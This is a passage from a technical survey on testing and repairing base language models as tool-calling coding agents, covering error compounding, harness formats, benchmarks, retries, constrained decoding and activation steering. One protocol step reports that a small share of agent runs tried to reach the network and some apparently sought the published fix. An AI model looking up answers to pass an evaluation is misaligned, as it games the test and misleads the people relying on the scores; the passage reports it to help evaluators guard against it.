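If stopping isn't tied to finished work, a model should sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late, and base models do both. Qin and colleagues had to reject submissions from models that hadn't yet edited a file, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base explicitly submitted its work in only 21% of runs, against 52% for the post-trained version. For MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 27% and 89%. Most of the base-model runs without a submission presumably reached the 30-step limit. The two versions of each model ran under different protocols, so these gaps don't isolate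 the effect of post-training.

Base models also tend to run on within a single response. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, up to 4.3% of base models' outputs reached the 4,000-token limit without stopping, compared with at most 0.12% of instruction-tuned models' outputs.

These results establish that base models don't reliably stop at the right point. Attributing this to the pretraining corpus is still an inference, and the corpus can't be the whole explanation, because fully post-trained agents also end tasks early.

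### How small errors multiply

A turn that needs a tool call succeeds only if the model gets through several steps in sequence. Let $c$ be the context at the start of the turn. The probability of a turn that the harness can use is

$$P(\text{valid turn} \mid c) = P(\text{start} \mid c) \times P(\text{JSON} \mid c, \text{start}) \times P(\text{tag} \mid c, \text{start}, \text{JSON}) \times P(\text{stop} \mid c, \text{start}, \text{JSON}, \text{tag}),$$

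where the four events are that the model starts a call, writes valid JSON, closes the tag and ends its turn. Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, so the product is exact and needs no assumption of independence. It covers form only. A valid turn can still call the wrong tool.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A model starts a call with probability 0.90, writes valid JSON with probability 0.95, closes the tag with probability 0.97 and stops with probability 0.96:

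$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \approx 0.80.$$

Each step has a fairly low failure rate, but together they cause one turn in five to fail. Ten such turns in a row succeed with probability $0.80^{10}$, or about 10%. If each turn succeeded with probability 0.97, the ten-turn figure would be 74%, but the four steps would have to average about 0.992 each. Repairing only the weakest step, so that the model always starts a call, raises the ten-turn figure to about 29%.

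Multiplying per-turn success rates assumes that every turn has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier turns, and that one invalid turn ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete. With success rate $p$ per turn, its chance of finishing falls to one half after about $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ turns, which is about three turns at $p = 0.80$ and 23 at $p = 0.97$.

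They then tested the assumption of constant accuracy on models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and on every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of runs would still have had no mistakes.

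Part of the decline came from the length of the context, and part from the mistakes in it. When Sinha and colleagues inserted more errors into the history, accuracy on later turns fell further. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. If base models behave similarly, the simple calculation overestimates accuracy after a first mistake.

It may be too pessimistic in other respects. A model can retry a bad call, and valid calls already in its context may make the next call more likely to be valid. Yu and colleagues scored base models by the probability they assigned to a known good action. The score predicted post-trained performance better when it excluded the formatting around the call, and the improvement was largest on a set of tasks where the good action often came early. They hypothesize that a base model assigns low probability to the formatting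 until it has seen several examples. The first calls would then be the hardest, and a single average success rate per turn would hide this.

### Absent skill or unexpressed skill

A model may write no valid tool calls because it never learned how during pretraining, or because it learned how but gives other continuations a much higher probability. These two explanations predict different results.

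| Test | If the skill is absent | If the skill is present but rarely expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample many times | Almost no valid calls, however many attempts | A few valid calls among many failures |
| Show examples in the prompt | Little change, or copies of the examples | A sharp rise in valid calls with new arguments |
| Compare a right answer with a wrong one | Probabilities no better than chance | The right answer usually more probable |
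| Train briefly on a narrow set | Gains confined to similar tasks | Gains on tasks unlike the training set |

The most thorough test of these predictions, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concerns ordinary instructions. It first measured how often two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80% of the time before instruction tuning and 77% after it, while OLMo-7B did so about 74% of the time in both cases. The base models could already match answers to instructions, although they rarely produced those answers.

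They then fine-tuned the models on about 1,000 responses with the instructions deleted, so the data didn't show which answer suited which question. Llama-2-7B tuned this way won 43% of comparisons against a normally instruction-tuned version, as judged by another language model. The base model without this fine-tuning won 2.4%. A model fine-tuned only on poems still gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions and won 23%, but one fine-tuned on chess games answered almost everything with chess moves.

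Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the output probabilities of Llama-2-7B with three handwritten rules, without fine-tuning the model. One rule slowly raised the probability of the end token, one penalized tokens already used, and one changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens throughout. The adjusted model won 24% of comparisons. Removing the end-token rule lowered this to 10%, the largest drop from removing any one of the three. Part of these models' apparent inability to answer was therefore a problem with stopping and repetition.

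One objection is that the corpora may have contained instruction data, which would have given the models some instruction tuning. OLMo-7B serves as a control because its developers did not intentionally include any such data, and its results were similar. A more serious limit is that questions followed by answers are common on the web but tool calls followed by results are not, so a finding about answers may not hold for tool calls.

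There is less evidence on tool calls, but it supports the same conclusion about their format. Yu and colleagues gave six base models only the task statements from SWE-bench Verified, and five of the six solved no tasks. On another benchmark, one of those five, Nemotron-3-Super-Base, was given a successful trajectory up to the step before the fix. It solved 35% of tasks at least once in 32 attempts, although much of the work was already done. In Santillana's VectraYX-1B, about 2,200 steps of further training raised the share of well-formed calls on the tool-training examples from 10% to 96%, even though the model had initially assigned almost no probability to the tool-call token. The vector that represents that token hardly changed.

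However, writing a valid tool call and using it well seem to be separate skills. The retrained VectraYX-1B passed only 54% of prompts about names and addresses it hadn't seen in training. Qin and colleagues saw a similar split while pretraining their own model. After a stage that added questions, answers and instructions but no agent trajectories, valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but the model still solved only 10% of the coding tasks. That stage also used higher-quality text and a lower learning rate, so the instructions may not account for the whole increase, but the model didn't need agent trajectories to get the format right.

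The explanation that pretrained models have the ability but don't express it fits the format of calls better than the decisions about which call to make, what to do after an error and when to finish. Even for format, a prompt alone may not be enough, because a call with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is effectively absent until something raises that probability. One can test this by comparing the probability of a call's first token after the task alone with its probability after two or three worked examples. A sharp rise suggests that prompting can recover the format, but if the probability barely changes, the model probably needs training.

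## Testing a base model as an agent without training it

Researchers also used worked examples in the prompt to first get a base model to complete the tool-calling loop, in Yao and colleagues' ReAct experiments on PaLM-540B. In question answering, ReAct prompting with tools scored 2 points lower than step-by-step reasoning from memory on HotpotQA and almost 5 points higher on FEVER.

The method did better on tasks made up of actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household chores, such as finding a lamp and examining an object under it. PaLM-540B solved 71% of 134 new games when its prompt included two worked examples of the same kind of chore, but 45% at best when the examples left out the thoughts. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each kind of chore, solved 37%. In WebShop, a simulated online store, PaLM-540B bought a product that met every requirement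 in 40% of cases, compared with 29% for a model trained on about 1,000 human demonstrations and 60% for human experts.

The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Yao and colleagues wrote three examples for each kind of chore and tried all six ordered pairs as prompts. The 71% comes from the best of the six prompts, while the average was 57% and the worst 48%. With the best prompts, text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, solved 78%. Its lead over the base model was smaller than the gap between the base model's best and worst prompts.

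The action format probably helped too, because a command such as `search[High Plains]` fits on one line and needs no escaping. When Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failed HotpotQA runs by hand, 47% involved faulty reasoning, including loops of repeated thoughts and actions, and 23% involved a search that found nothing useful. Most of the rest had a correct answer that didn't match the reference wording, and the researchers needed no category for actions that the harness couldn't read.

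*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success on ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test task, and finds that even swapping in synonyms can affect performance. If so, a high score partly measures how well a model copies a similar example. Such a score still shows that a base model can keep the loop going, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar task.

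### Starting from the task statement alone

Fixing a bug in a real software project takes longer and offers no such pattern to copy. Yu and colleagues gave six base models only the task statement to start from. The table compares these models' SWE-bench Verified scores with those of their post-trained versions.

| Model family | Base model, task statement only | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
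| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.0% | 38.8% |

These scores are useless for choosing a base model to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nemotron-3-Nano-Base both score zero, although their post-trained versions are 42 points apart. Qwen has the only score above zero, but its post-trained version ranks fourth. Yu and colleagues think Qwen's score reflects familiarity with agent-formatted text more than coding ability.

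Scores cluster at zero because small failures compound over a long task. A model that writes half its turns correctly can therefore get the same score as one that writes no valid turns, or one that can't program.

Yu and colleagues' other test shows that a lack of coding skill alone doesn't explain the zeros. They started the base model just before the step that fixed the bug and gave it three turns to finish, with the harness supplying the opening characters of each call. Within 32 attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base solved 84% of 98 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Nemotron-3-Nano-Base solved 36%. On 120 tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the DeepSeek model solved 46% and the Nemotron model solved 2.5%.

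This test is generous because 32 attempts give the model many chances to succeed by luck. Even so, a model that solves most tasks from this point but none from the beginning must be failing in the steps between them.

### ASAP: the run as a text to continue

Qin and colleagues tried to remove as many of those failures as they could without changing the model's weights. Their framework, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), patches existing agent harnesses so that the base model only has to continue a document.

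The harness sends plain text to the model, with no chat template and no system prompt. Each step begins with a Markdown heading, `## Thinking`, and the model writes a thought in ordinary prose followed by a command between XML tags. A step looks like this:

```
I should find where the date parser lives.

<bash>
grep -rn "def parse_date" src/
</bash>

<observation>
src/utils.py:41:def parse_date(text):
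</observation>
```

The model writes everything up to the closing `bash` tag, where generation stops. The harness runs the command, adds the observation and prompts the model for the next step. The command needs no escaping, and the model has no separate turn structure to manage because thought and action come from a single completion. Qin and colleagues chose this layout because it resembles the shell logs and structured text in base models' pretraining data.

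Before the base model's first step, the harness inserts the first three steps of a post-trained model's run on the same task (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7). These steps usually list the files in the project or open a few that look relevant. Every base model gets the same three steps for a given task. Qin and colleagues stopped at three because longer openings sometimes gave away part of the fix.

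The harness intervenes only when the model submits before making an edit or repeats an action. It gives one hint for each fault and ends the run if the same fault occurs again. Otherwise the run continues until the model submits or reaches 30 steps, with up to 2,048 tokens per step.

Qin and colleagues ran each of six base models eight times on every task. The table gives percentages, except in the column for tasks solved in all eight runs, which gives a count out of 500. SWE-agent and OpenHands are coding harnesses, Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus of research questions.

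| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent, pass@1 | Same, pass@8 | Same, solved in all eight runs | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, pass@1 | BrowseComp-Plus, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 | 33.0 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
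| GLM-4.5-Base | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B-Base | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |

All six models scored above zero on every benchmark, and their scores differed enough to be informative. Repeated runs also revealed unreliability that the average hides. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved nearly a quarter of the SWE-bench tasks at least once under SWE-agent, but it solved none of them in every run.

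The harness still affects the score. Qwen3.5-9B-Base gained 11 points moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base lost three. The two harnesses rank the models in much the same order, so comparisons within one harness are more reliable than any single score. ASAP can also distinguish checkpoints from one pretraining run, and its ranking of four of the models stayed the same after a light round of SFT.

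### How much the format and the opening steps contribute

Qin and colleagues varied the format and the number of opening steps on a random sample of 100 SWE-bench tasks, with three runs per task.

| Setting | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5-Base, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown only | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML only | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown with XML (standard) | 33.00% | 42.00% |
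| Standard format, no opening steps | 24.00% | 28.00% |
| Standard format, one opening step | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| Standard format, three opening steps | 33.00% | 42.00% |

The format has the larger effect. With the same weights and tasks, Qwen solved 13 of 300 runs in JSON and 99 in Markdown with XML. Testing it only in JSON would have made it look nearly useless as an agent. The combined format also beat Markdown alone and XML alone for both models, which suggests that clear boundaries and room for ordinary prose both help.

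The opening steps raise Qwen's score by 9 points and MiMo's by 14. They demonstrate the format and show the model which files another agent thought worth reading, but it isn't clear how much each of these helps. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps didn't reveal the solution. They also replaced the steps with a new set from GLM-5.3-Flash, which changed the scores by at most 3 points, so the results are unlikely to depend on one lucky set. But both sets came from capable agents working on the same task, so both could contain useful hints. Opening steps from an unrelated task would separate the two effects, because they would show the format without revealing anything about the bug.

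### Reading the two studies together

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base is the only model that appears in both direct tests on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 20.2% of tasks in Yu and colleagues' test and 24% under ASAP without opening steps. The results are compatible, since the harnesses differ and the 24% comes from a sample of 100 tasks. With three opening steps, the model solved 34% of the full benchmark.

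Together, the studies show that some base models can complete real coding tasks without any change to their weights, and that how the harness presents a task can change the score severalfold. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 28% of its sample without being given any opening steps, so Qwen isn't the only base model that can start from a task statement.

The studies don't establish that ASAP would help a model that scores zero. All five models that scored zero belong to the DeepSeek and Nemotron families, and Qin and colleagues tested neither family. Those models might do well with an easier format, or they might have been trained on too little agent-like text for the format to help. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base under ASAP would largely settle the question.

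### Substitutes that need no agent run

Running an agent thousands of times is expensive, and a developer learns little from it if every score is zero. Several groups have therefore turned recorded trajectories into questions that a base model can answer in one step.

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) built *APTBench* from successful runs by agents and people, which they cut at various points. In some questions the model must choose the best next plan from a list, and in others it must write the exact next command. Further questions test narrower skills, such as finding a bug or checking which statements a web page supports. The benchmark has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on research, and most prompts include three solved examples. Average scores on the software questions ranged from 23% for Llama3.2-3B to 53% for Kimi K2, both base models.

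A base model can still fail a single-step question because of formatting. GLM-4.5's base model scored exactly 0% on writing the next command in a bug-fixing run, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The larger model's score looks more like a problem with the output format or the long prompt than a missing skill.

Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions and found a more basic problem. They judged 727 (43.2%) invalid because the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. One question listed the same sentence as options A and C but accepted only A, an error that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Among questions about handling errors, 90.5% failed the audit. The exact percentage of invalid questions deserves some caution, because the audit relied on automated review against a rubric and the team was proposing a rival test.

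The flawed questions still predict post-trained performance quite well. Across ten base models, the average APTBench score had a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order) with the post-trained versions' results on SWE-bench Verified. Even the error-handling questions reached 0.77. Stronger models presumably do better on almost any test that rewards careful reading. A high correlation therefore can't show that a benchmark measures the skill it is named for, which matters when diagnosing why a particular model fails.

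*Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small Tencent model, adds questions about tools to APTBench. The model being tested either picks a tool from a list or fills in the parameters for a tool already chosen. The Llama3.1-8B base model scored 64% on these questions but 24% on the coding questions. The tool questions leave out much of what goes wrong in a live loop, because the model doesn't have to carry on after an error or decide whether to call a tool at all.

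Yu and colleagues' own substitute measures how probable a model finds a good action. They replay a successful trajectory and run the project's tests after the code changes to find the decisive step, which is the first one that makes the tests pass. They then show the base model everything before that step and add up the information, in bits, that it would need to predict the action:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in S} \log_2 p(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

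Here $S$ is the set of tokens in the action and $|B|$ is the action's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable. A lower value means the model assigns the action a higher probability.

On one set of trajectories, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored 0.092 bits per byte and Nemotron-3-Nano-Base scored 0.149. For a 500-byte action, that is 46 bits against about 75, so Qwen assigns the action a probability several hundred million times higher. Qwen's chance of writing exactly those 500 bytes is still only about 1 in 70 trillion. Bits per byte is useful for comparing models but is almost no guide to how often a model will succeed, since many different edits can fix the same bug.

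Scoring base models only on the decisive step ranks them well. With trajectories from DeepSWE, the rank correlation between these scores and the models' SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training was 0.96 across the ten models. Scoring every step gave 0.92, and HumanEval, a standard test of writing short functions, gave -0.39. Ten models are too few to make much of the difference between 0.96 and 0.92, but HumanEval clearly ranked the models poorly.

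The measure is of limited use for diagnosing tool calls because its score leaves out the call's formatting. A model can score well and still be unable to write a call. The measure correctly ranks DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base above Nemotron-3-Ultra-Base, but neither model solved any task when given only the task statement.

### A test protocol

The following protocol combines the most useful parts of these studies. It assumes a coding task with automatic tests, but most of it also applies to other tools.

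1. **Replay a known success.** Feed a recorded, successful trajectory through the harness and confirm that the tests pass. Yu and colleagues use this control to catch faults in the replay before they score any model. A post-trained model from the same family should then complete at least some tasks on the same server.

2. **Use plain text first.** Send the prompt to the completion interface without a chat template. Let the model think in prose and put one command between tags, and stop generation at the closing tag.

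3. **Vary the opening steps.** Run each task with no opening steps, with three from an unrelated task and with three from the same task. Give every model the same ones. Check that the openings contain no part of the fix and that the tests still fail after them.

4. **Test the format you will deploy.** If the finished product needs JSON calls, run a JSON condition as well. Plain text shows what the model can do under good conditions, and the gap between the two shows how much the required format costs.

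5. **Parse strictly.** Count a call only if it has the right structure, names a tool on offer and supplies usable arguments. Santillana found that a lenient harness, which looked for keywords, had given VectraYX-1B its best tool-use scores at a checkpoint that wrote no well-formed calls. The strict test also checked for arguments that differed from the training example, to rule out recitation.

6. **Limit the help and record it.** One hint per fault is reasonable. Log every hint, so that readers can see how many successes depended on one.

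7. **Repeat each task.** ASAP's main results use eight runs at a temperature of 0.7. Report pass@1, pass@8 and the number of tasks solved every time. If a task succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the standard estimate of its pass@k is
$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$
Two successes in eight runs, for example, give a pass@4 of 79%.

8. **Choose a sample large enough for the question.** Eight runs on all 500 SWE-bench tasks mean 4,000 runs and up to 120,000 model turns. A sample of 100 tasks is enough to spot a gap like the one between JSON and tagged text. At a success rate of one third, however, its margin of error can reach 9 points either way, so it can't separate two similar models.

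9. **Watch the network.** An agent with internet access could look up the published fix. In 24,000 ASAP runs, only 0.6% tried to reach the network and 0.07% seemed to be looking for a solution. Blocking access is still easier than explaining it afterwards.

10. **If every score is zero, move closer to the solution.** Start the model just before the decisive step and allow several attempts. The likelihood of the decisive action can then rank models that still solve nothing.

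The pattern across these conditions is more informative than any one score:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fails with no opening steps, succeeds with three from an unrelated task | The model needs to see the format, and worked examples may be enough |
| Succeeds only with opening steps from the same task | The model has trouble finding its way around the problem |
| Succeeds with tagged text, fails with JSON | The call format is the main obstacle |
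| Succeeds only from just before the decisive step | The model can finish a fix but can't sustain the work that leads to it |
| High pass@8, few tasks solved every time | The ability is there but unreliable |
| Fails everywhere, with mostly valid calls | The model probably lacks the coding skill |
| Fails everywhere, with few valid calls | The test can't yet say anything about coding skill |

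## Repairs that leave the weights unchanged

If a base model does well with tagged text and badly with JSON, the easiest repair is to deploy it with tagged text. Keeping a few opening steps in the prompt takes little more effort. When the product requires JSON calls, or tagged text isn't enough, the remaining options, from least to most effort, are tolerant parsing, retries, masking invalid tokens, forcing a call, and steering the model's internal state. Nearly all the evidence comes from post-trained models, so for a base model it mostly suggests what to try.

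### Tolerant parsing

A tolerant parser accepts calls that a strict one would reject for trivial reasons. It uses no model time, and it repairs only malformed calls. It might, for example, remove a copied speaker label. The parser in Gumaan's experiments initially lacked this rule, and the label appeared more often with some harnesses than others. This distorted the comparison between harnesses, so Gumaan had to repeat a full run of experiments. If the text inside a call isn't valid JSON, the parser used for *ASA* tries to read it as Python data, which may use single quotation marks.

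Rules like these are safe when the text has only one sensible reading. Adding a missing bracket is riskier, because the model may have hit the length limit before finishing the call. The repaired call could then overwrite a good file with a truncated one, though a truncated search query would do little harm.

Tolerant parsing can't help when the model writes no call, which happened in 18% of actions in Gumaan's live runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an instruction-tuned model. Searching the model's prose for keywords would only inflate the score, as it did in Santillana's lenient harness.

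### Retries with an error message

A retry has the failed attempt in its context, so the two attempts are not independent. In the earlier example, a model that got 80% of its turns right completed ten in a row about 10% of the time. One independent retry per turn would raise the per-turn success rate to 96% and the ten-turn success rate to 66%. If a failure cut the chance of success on the retry to 50%, those rates would be 90% and 35%.

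Gumaan found that small models tend to copy a failed call, which suggests that the second attempt is often worse than the first. Adding the tool's signature and a hint about the right argument to the error message barely changed the probability of a repeat, while quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat more likely.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each, always choosing the most probable token.

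| How the harness treats a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the error | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the call but blocks the same string | 42% | 8% | 12% |
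| Uses the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Some random sampling would make deleting the attempt less harmful, because the same context would no longer always produce the same call. The description and the block reduced repetition, but neither helped the model solve more tasks. The instruction raised the success rate, but its effect on repetition was within the margin of error. Gumaan has no firm explanation for this. The study tested only one tiny model on 24 tasks, so its repetition results are more reliable than its success rates.

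A study of robot control is more encouraging. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 vision-language models on 1,503 tasks with a simulated robot arm and counted malformed turns, meaning those with a missing, unreadable or invalid call. For each model, at most 4% of runs reached a point after which every remaining turn was malformed. Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking made such errors in 1,351 runs and later wrote a valid call in all of them. The paper labels this model "Base", but it is post-trained.

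However, "later on" is a generous standard. The model produced 4,257 faulty turns in those 1,351 runs, about three per run, and went on to change something in the scene in only 404 of the runs. It completed 8% of all its tasks.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can copy a bad call twice and then write a valid one. They also cover different errors. Many of Gumaan's failed calls were well formed but had a wrong name or argument, whereas Wang and colleagues counted mainly format failures. Retries are useful, but the harness should cap them and replace the failed call with a short description. Neither study tested a base model, but instruction tuning reduced repetition in Ivgi and colleagues' experiments, so base models are probably at least as prone to copying.

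### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls as the model generates them. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a formal grammar defines the acceptable outputs and the decoder blocks every token that would provably violate it. At each step, a parser determines which tokens can follow the text so far. *SynCode* (2024), an early system of this kind, keeps this check fast by using the parser's state to look up precomputed token masks.

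For a tool call, the server builds the grammar from the tool definitions. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives a simple case: after an opening brace, the next character must be a quotation mark, which starts a key, or a closing brace, which makes an empty object. The weather tool has two required arguments, so in its arguments object the grammar would rule out the closing brace as well. Suppose the model has reached this point:

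```
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "
```

The definition allows two units. If each candidate is a single token, with made-up probabilities, the mask has this effect:

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| celsius | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| kelvin | 0.20 | 0 |
| fahrenheit | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 |

The decoder sets the forbidden tokens to zero and divides the others by their total, here 0.70. In general, with $V_C$ as the set of permitted tokens,

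$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)}{Z_t} \ \text{ for } s_t \in V_C, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C} P(s).$$

Every permitted token leaves at least one way to complete a valid call. So if the model finishes before the length limit, the call will parse, name an available tool and contain the required fields. The model may still choose the wrong tool, specify the wrong Paris, or make a call when none was needed to answer the question.

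The mask can hide an error. For example, a model writing the line `print("Hello")` into a file through a JSON call may fail to escape the first quotation mark. The unescaped quotation mark ends the JSON string, so the mask blocks `Hello` and permits only what can follow a finished string. The model has to close the call, and the harness writes a file containing `print(`. Without the mask, the same mistake would have caused a parsing error and a retry.

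Slow generation used to be a serious objection to constrained decoding. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, had Qwen3-4B, a post-trained model, write recipes as JSON. With Outlines, a common constrained decoding program, all of the output was valid, but generation was up to six times slower. Newer methods have reduced this slowdown. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports computing masks for JSON up to 30 times faster than earlier methods, with overall speed close to unconstrained generation.

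### Whether masking harms the answer

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reasoned less accurately when answering in a JSON schema than in free text, and several later papers found the same. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests why this could hurt models with fewer than 3 billion parameters most. A small model may need to write down its intermediate results, and a rigid schema forces them into fields designed for software, so the model may give a wrong answer in a valid format.

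Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the comparisons behind this view changed the prompt and the output format along with the mask. They prove that if the correct answer $Y^*$ fits the grammar, and the prompt and reasoning stay the same, then masking can't make it less likely:

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*),$$

because each $Z_t$ is at most 1. Their experiments agree. One task was to join the last letters of four names. After the model had reasoned freely, masking the final answer raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The mask also required exactly four letters, so it told the model something about the answer. Gains from enforcing the format alone were less consistent.

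The proof takes the reasoning as given, so it doesn't justify a schema that leaves no room to reason. Constraining the output also doesn't make the model better at choosing between valid values. In the weather example, "fahrenheit" became more likely along with "celsius". Both sides' results support letting an agent reason in free text and constraining only the call. Nguyen and colleagues tested short answers in simple formats, so the benefit for long tool calls is an extrapolation.

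### Forced tool choice

Many servers have a setting that requires a tool call. The server applies the mask from the first token of the answer, so the model can't reply in prose or end its turn immediately. This prevents missing calls and empty outputs, even in a model that gives the tool-call token a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Such a model then has to continue from an opening to which it assigned a very low probability. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) warns that a forced template can also cause odd behavior by splitting the text into tokens unnaturally. Base models can handle forced openings in at least some settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base did so when Yu and colleagues' harness supplied the opening of each call, although it also had most of a successful trajectory in its context.

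Forcing makes the model call a tool even when it doesn't need one. The nearest measurement comes from *ASA*, where pushing the model's internal state toward a call on every prompt raised unneeded calls from 15% to 50%. Forcing also prevents the model from ending a task in the usual way, with a final answer in prose. The harness must either offer a "finish" tool or stop forcing once it has the results it needs.

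A less restrictive option is to apply the mask only when the model would otherwise stop. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes freely for up to 600 tokens, and the required format takes effect when it would otherwise end the text. In an agent, this could add a tool call after a sentence like "I'll look that up for you." That use is untested, and it would also need a "finish" option.

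Requiring a tool call can fail if the developer has also set a schema for the final answer, as in the case of the datasheet agent, where the schema stopped the tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reports the same fault in several post-trained models. Requiring a call didn't always restore tool use in those models, but running the tools first without the schema and then generating the final answer with it did.

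### Steering the model's internal state

Forcing takes the decision to call a tool away from the model. *ASA* instead tries to correct that decision using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a linear classifier on the layer 18 activations separated prompts that needed a tool from those that didn't with a score of 0.9996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the model called a tool for only 11% of the prompts that needed one, and for 15% of those that didn't.

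The researchers averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that points toward calling a tool. They computed one direction for all prompts and one for each of four domains: mathematics, code, search and translation. For a new prompt, small classifiers estimate the domain and whether a tool is needed. The method then changes the activations $h$ at the last token of the prompt, once, before the model starts writing:

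$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_{\text{domain}} + \beta\, v_{\text{global}}).$$

The gate $g$ is $+1$ if the classifier confidently predicts that a tool is needed, $-1$ if it confidently predicts that none is, and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the general direction.

| Starting model (all instruction-tuned) | Needed calls made | Unneeded calls made |
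|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0%, unchanged | 0%, unchanged |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 11% → 35% | 15% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5, 8B | 30% → 51% | 28% → 6% |
| Llama, 8B | 44% → 72% | 8% → 7% |

The Llama result is somewhat flattering, because it uses the best strength for each domain.

Other repairs of the 1.5B model had a worse trade-off between needed and unneeded calls than steering did. Worked examples in the prompt raised needed calls to 21% but unneeded ones to 27%. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights raised needed calls to 58%, more than steering did, but unneeded ones to 46%.

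The near-perfect classifier may partly detect the prompts' topic or wording, because the prompts came from public datasets sorted by rules. Its accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model represents the need for a tool. The direction does affect behavior, though. At a moderate strength, adding it raised the probability of the call marker by about 5.5 percentage points, subtracting it lowered the probability by the same amount, and a random direction had almost no effect.

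Steering improves the decision to call a tool but makes the calls worse. In the 1.5B model, the share of calls that named a valid tool fell from 96% to 74%, though constrained decoding could prevent invalid names. Steering also requires labeled prompts, access to the model's activations, and a separate search for the right layer in each model. It failed on the 0.5B model, which suggests that it can only strengthen an existing tendency, so it is a doubtful choice for a base model that almost never calls tools.

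### When to train instead

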